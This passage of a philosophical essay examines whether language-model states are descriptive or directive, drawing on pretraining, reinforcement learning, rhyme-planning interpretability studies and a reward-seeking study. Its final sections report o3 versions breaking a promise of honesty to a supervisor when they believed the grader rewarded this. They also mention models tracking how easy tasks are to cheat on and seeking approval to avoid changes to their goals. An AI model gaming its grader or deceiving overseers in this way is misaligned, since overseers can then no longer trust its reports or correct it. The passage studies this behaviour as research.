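Engineers can also train one network to imitate another. Butlin considers an imitator that learns, from examples of the right move in each situation, to play exactly like a system with goals. On his account the imitator has no goals, because its training was never sensitive to what the moves led to. On Millikan's definition, its moves may still have the function of scoring points, because they are in a sense copies of the original's moves, which persisted because they led to points. But the activations that produce the imitator's moves are not copies of anything in the original network, so their functions can come only from the imitator's own training, which favoured matching the original's moves.

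## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and direction of fit

Language models learn partly by imitation and partly from the results of their own outputs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. This is imitation, and an imitator can behave like the system it copies without sharing its goals. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own text, a grader (a person, another network or an automatic test) scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

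This suggests a simple view of direction of fit. Pretraining corrects a model when its predictions fail to match the text, so it should produce descriptive representations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it should produce directive ones. If this were right, we could tell a state's direction of fit from the stage of training that formed it.

### One token, two kinds of training

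Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens. It computes these from a raw score for each token, and training changes the weights to push the raw scores up or down. In pretraining, the push on each raw score is 1 minus the token's probability if that token comes next in the text, and 0 minus its probability if not. If the third token comes next, the pushes are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8.

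Now suppose the model is writing its own text and picks the third token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the program calculates the same three numbers and multiplies them by the *advantage*, which is how much better the output scored than expected.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Push if the text contains the third token | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
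| Push if the model picks the third token, advantage +1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Push if the model picks the third token, advantage −1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

The pushes in the second and third rows are identical, so nobody could tell from this one change to the weights whether the model was learning to describe or to act. The difference is that the program favoured the third token in pretraining because it was in the text, and in reinforcement learning because the model's own output scored well.

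Over many rounds, pretraining makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best. If this text continues with the three tokens 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the pushes of pretraining cancel out on average and the probabilities stay the same. But if a grader gives one point for the third token and nothing for the others, the average pushes are −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16, and the model moves towards always choosing the third token.

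Pretraining and reinforcement learning do not correspond exactly to the two directions of fit. Reinforcement learning can produce either direction, depending on what the grader rewards. For example, if a suitable scoring rule rewards a model for rain forecasts that match how often it rains, reinforcement will make the forecasts match the weather. The method used in pretraining can also teach a model to act. Engineers often train a model to predict the responses in examples where somebody followed an instruction, and the model then follows instructions itself.

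### Probable text and true text

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account of task functions to the two stages of training. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. "Warsaw" is still a success for a model that has only had pretraining, because it is still the most probable continuation, but it is now a mistake for a model whose later training favoured true answers. Pretraining never penalises a continuation for being false, whereas human raters can mark an answer down for that reason.

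Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only by how truthful they are, and training then makes the better answers more likely. The states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the facts.

Pretraining may sometimes favour such states as well. Williams points out that a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might still use the real capitals of countries, by starting from the right answer and moving away from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that keeping track of the situation a text describes is an efficient way to predict the text, because there are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. They think this probably happens only in limited domains, such as board game moves.

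Williams also proposes a way to test which correspondence a model relies on. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to correspond more closely either to countries' real capitals or to the pairs of names that occur together most often, such as Australia and Sydney, and see which adjustment improves performance more. "Performance" has to mean producing probable text if the model has only had pretraining, and giving true answers if later training favoured truth. In one experiment that Williams discusses, researchers moved activations away from the values that corresponded to a city's real location, and two models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that these models had only had pretraining, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true.

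Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training gives a model's inner states content about the world. A model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and Grindrod expects that it would also do this impressively. But a state's function depends on what helped it to persist in its actual history. A model that learns from records of Othello games can predict moves by tracking the board because those moves depend on the board, even if such text could also be produced without one.

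Grindrod also objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. This seems right, since a frog's signal can be about food even though a frog does nothing very impressive. The premise that fine-tuning is marginal has also become weaker since 2024. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a 2026 blog post that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do.

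Grindrod thinks a model's *outputs* are meaningful anyway, because they belong to a language that already exists. If so, a sentence can have a different direction of fit from the state that produced it. For example, a model that has only been pretrained may correctly predict that a character in a story will say "Close the door!" The sentence is an order in English, but the state that produced it may only describe what the character is about to say.

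### Facts and results

Models are often trained for truth by reinforcement. This should strengthen their descriptions, although on the simple view it should produce directives. When a model is asked for the capital of Poland, the answer "Warsaw" scores well only if Warsaw is already the capital. A state that leads to this answer therefore relies on a fact that it does nothing to bring about, which makes it descriptive by both Millikan's and Shea's definitions.

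Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that two other common aims of fine-tuning, helpfulness and harmlessness, also depend on the world. They don't distinguish the three aims by direction of fit, but truth is a condition that an answer relies on, whereas helping or harming somebody is an effect of the answer. Training for helpfulness could therefore favour states because of what they bring about.

However, it does so only if the effects influence the score. A rater usually compares two pieces of advice on mending a bicycle before anyone has tried either. The training then favours advice that seems helpful, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe the immediate pressure on language models as one to find "plausible or pleasant" continuations. If a grader instead runs a program the model has written and checks whether it works, the score depends on an actual result.

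In a robotic system called SayCan, a language model breaks down a request, such as cleaning up a spilled drink, into steps that a robot can carry out. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the language model gets no further training from the robot's successes and failures. Its states cause the robot to fetch a sponge, but this effect isn't why those states persisted. By contrast, in more recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, training links what the robot sees and does to whether it succeeds. Some states in these models persist because they help to choose actions that change the world in the required way, which is what a directive needs.

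Even then, the kind of score doesn't determine the content of every inner state. Suppose a model earns a point for writing a program that sorts a list correctly. One state might register that the list could be empty, and another might lead the model to write a line that handles empty lists. The training algorithm applies the same advantage to the whole output, so it strengthens both states together. But the model relies on the fact that the list could be empty, whereas it produces the extra line. Similarly, the monkeys that earned juice by judging coloured dots had both descriptive and directive states, although they received only one kind of reward.

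### Predictions that become actions

In pretraining, a model's prediction never affects the text. If the model predicts "cat" and the next word is "dog", it continues from "dog". When a model generates text, the token it chooses becomes part of the text it continues from, so the token is both a prediction and an act.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes models with a state that represents a coming word, such as "accountant", and makes them write "an" rather than "a" before it. Removing this state changes what they write. During pretraining, the state would have been useful because it helped to predict "an" in texts where "accountant" followed. It could not have put "accountant" in those texts, because they were already written. As far as pretraining is concerned, the state is therefore a forecast whose truth condition is that "accountant" is coming.

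In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found a more elaborate case in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activation for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

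When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also added a pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems, and it ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. The earlier words of the line often changed to suit the new ending. For example, after a first line about moonlight, adding the "rabbit" pattern led the model to write a line in which the moon lit a white rabbit's path.

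This state looks like a plan because it leads the model to the same last word through different lines, which is the kind of flexibility that Ward's rule requires of directive representations. But pretraining could have produced such a state purely as a forecast. A poet who intends to end a line with "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead up to it, so a model that can guess the last word will also be better at predicting the words before it. The state would then describe how the poet's line will end. When the model writes its own poem, there is no poet to predict, and the forecast itself brings about the ending.

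The interventions show what the state does now, but not which of its effects training favoured. If graders later rewarded the model for whole poems, the state may have persisted partly because it led to lines that rhymed and made sense. It would then have the function of getting the line to end with "rabbit". It would also describe the line as going to end with "rabbit", because the earlier words fit only if it does. Intentions have this structure on Millikan's account, with one event as both the satisfaction condition and the truth condition.

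### When a planned word is not a plan

Later studies suggest that such planning is uneven across models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for it in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the larger models, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. They replaced these activations with ones from a poem that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model they tested, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In all the other models the swap had almost no effect, because those models got the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

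In those other models, the activations at the line break carry information about the rhyme, but no later computation seems to use it to choose the rhyme. These activations are like tree rings, and on Millikan's account they neither describe the coming rhyme nor direct the model to write it. In Gemma-3-27B, the later layers do use the activations to choose the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in the text to another.

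A model can use a planned word without the flexible kind of planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the state for a rhyme made larger Qwen-3 models end the line with a new rhyme, but the words in between often didn't prepare for it. When the same models received those words without the changed state, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This percentage is somewhat inflated because the experiment used only poems that the models had already rhymed successfully. Still, the state seems to influence the last word more than the words leading up to it.

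On a teleosemantic account, this difference matters for what makes the state a representation, but it doesn't determine direction of fit, because a forecast can guide the words in between and a directive might affect only the last word. To settle the direction of fit, we need to know why the state persisted.

### States that pass from one stage to the next

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts with the weights that pretraining produced. It may change the weights behind a particular state very little, but the state could still acquire a new function as well as its old one. For example, a forecast of the last word of a line could acquire the function of producing that word, if reinforcement would have removed the forecast had it led to worse poems.

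A state's survival through reinforcement is weak evidence that it has acquired a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that common fine-tuning methods train a model to score highly while keeping it reasonably close to its original behaviour. A state may survive just because changing it would have moved the model too far from that behaviour. To show that the state survived because of the reward, researchers would have to compare training runs in which it led to high scores with runs in which it didn't.

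Training history matters even if two models end up exactly alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that has been pretrained and fine-tuned, and another that has only been pretrained but by coincidence has the same weights. They hold that any states that owe their content to fine-tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second. The same reasoning applies to direction of fit. Both models would write the same couplet using the same activations, but the representation of "rabbit" might set a goal in the first model and only forecast a word in the second.

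The models' histories matter because they affect what would count as a failure, even though no one needs to know them to predict what the models will write next. Suppose a person interrupts both models and finishes the line with "habit". Both forecasts were wrong, but only the model with directive content also failed to achieve something it was supposed to achieve.

### Scores and expected scores

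The score in reinforcement learning is a good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation. The grader produces it, and the training program uses it to change the model. The program is supposed to make high-scoring outputs more common, but this serves the designers' purpose only if those outputs are good. So a high score both describes an output as good and directs the program to make similar outputs more likely. If a grader gives a high score to a flattering falsehood, the program may carry out the directive even though the description is wrong.

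This representation belongs to the training process, and the trained model doesn't have to contain anything like it. Many reinforcement methods also use a separate part that estimates how well an output will score. If the estimate is 0.6 and the output scores 1, the advantage is 0.4. The program then makes the output more likely and raises the estimate for similar cases. The estimate is supposed to match the scores that outputs get, and the program corrects it when it doesn't. The estimate is therefore descriptive, even though it is about reward and was produced by reinforcement.

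Other systems choose between possible actions by comparing estimates of this kind. Each estimate seems mainly descriptive until the system settles on one action, as do a monkey's representations of the branches it could jump to. An estimate may seem directive as well, because it influences what the system does, but the mechanism that picks the highest estimate makes the difference between registering that an action would be good and setting out to do it.

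### Does reinforcement teach models to please the grader?

Reinforcement favours whatever leads to high scores, but a state it favours need not direct the model to get a high score. A model could write programs that work, and reliably score well, without representing scores at all, just as people can want food without thinking of descendants. If every state that reinforcement favoured directed the model to get a high score, the model could have no other goal, and by the same reasoning every human desire would be a desire to reproduce.

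*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking more narrowly, as the extent to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that aims at what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend.

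To solve this, the researchers changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each to predict a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers did not just state the preferences in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

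They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. To complete one task, the model had to break its promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 points |
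| Later version | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 points |

A similar trend appeared in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

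This is better evidence of directive content than the rhyme experiments provide. When the invented documents gave a different description of what the grader rewards, the model changed its behaviour to suit. Just as the woman who wants to keep dry goes wherever she believes the umbrella is, the later version keeps or breaks its promise depending on what it believes will earn approval. Both actions would make sense if something in the model directs it towards the grader's approval and can combine with different beliefs about how to get it.

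The result also fits the simple view rather well, since predicting documents changed a belief while reinforcement seems to have strengthened an aim. But reinforcement probably improved descriptions too, because a model that aims at a grader's approval does better if it can predict what the grader will check. Højmark and colleagues report that in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, states that distinguish tasks by how easy they are to cheat on became more pronounced during training. Researchers could also lower the model's score by counteracting its representation of the grader. This shows that the model uses the representation, but not that the representation is directive, since interfering with a purely descriptive one could also lower the score.

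The experiments with o3 measured behaviour and did not identify an inner state that directs the model towards approval. The later version might have learned many separate habits of checking what a grader prefers and doing it, rather than a single such state. The experiments also tested versions from training that had received no safety training, on a limited range of tasks, so they don't show how strongly a released model would favour a grader.

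They also do not show that approval is what the model ultimately pursues. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking. Researchers could adapt Papineau's test of what someone pursues for its own sake by adding documents that say nobody will use the grader's scores for anything. If the model then stopped favouring the grader, it was probably seeking approval only as a means.
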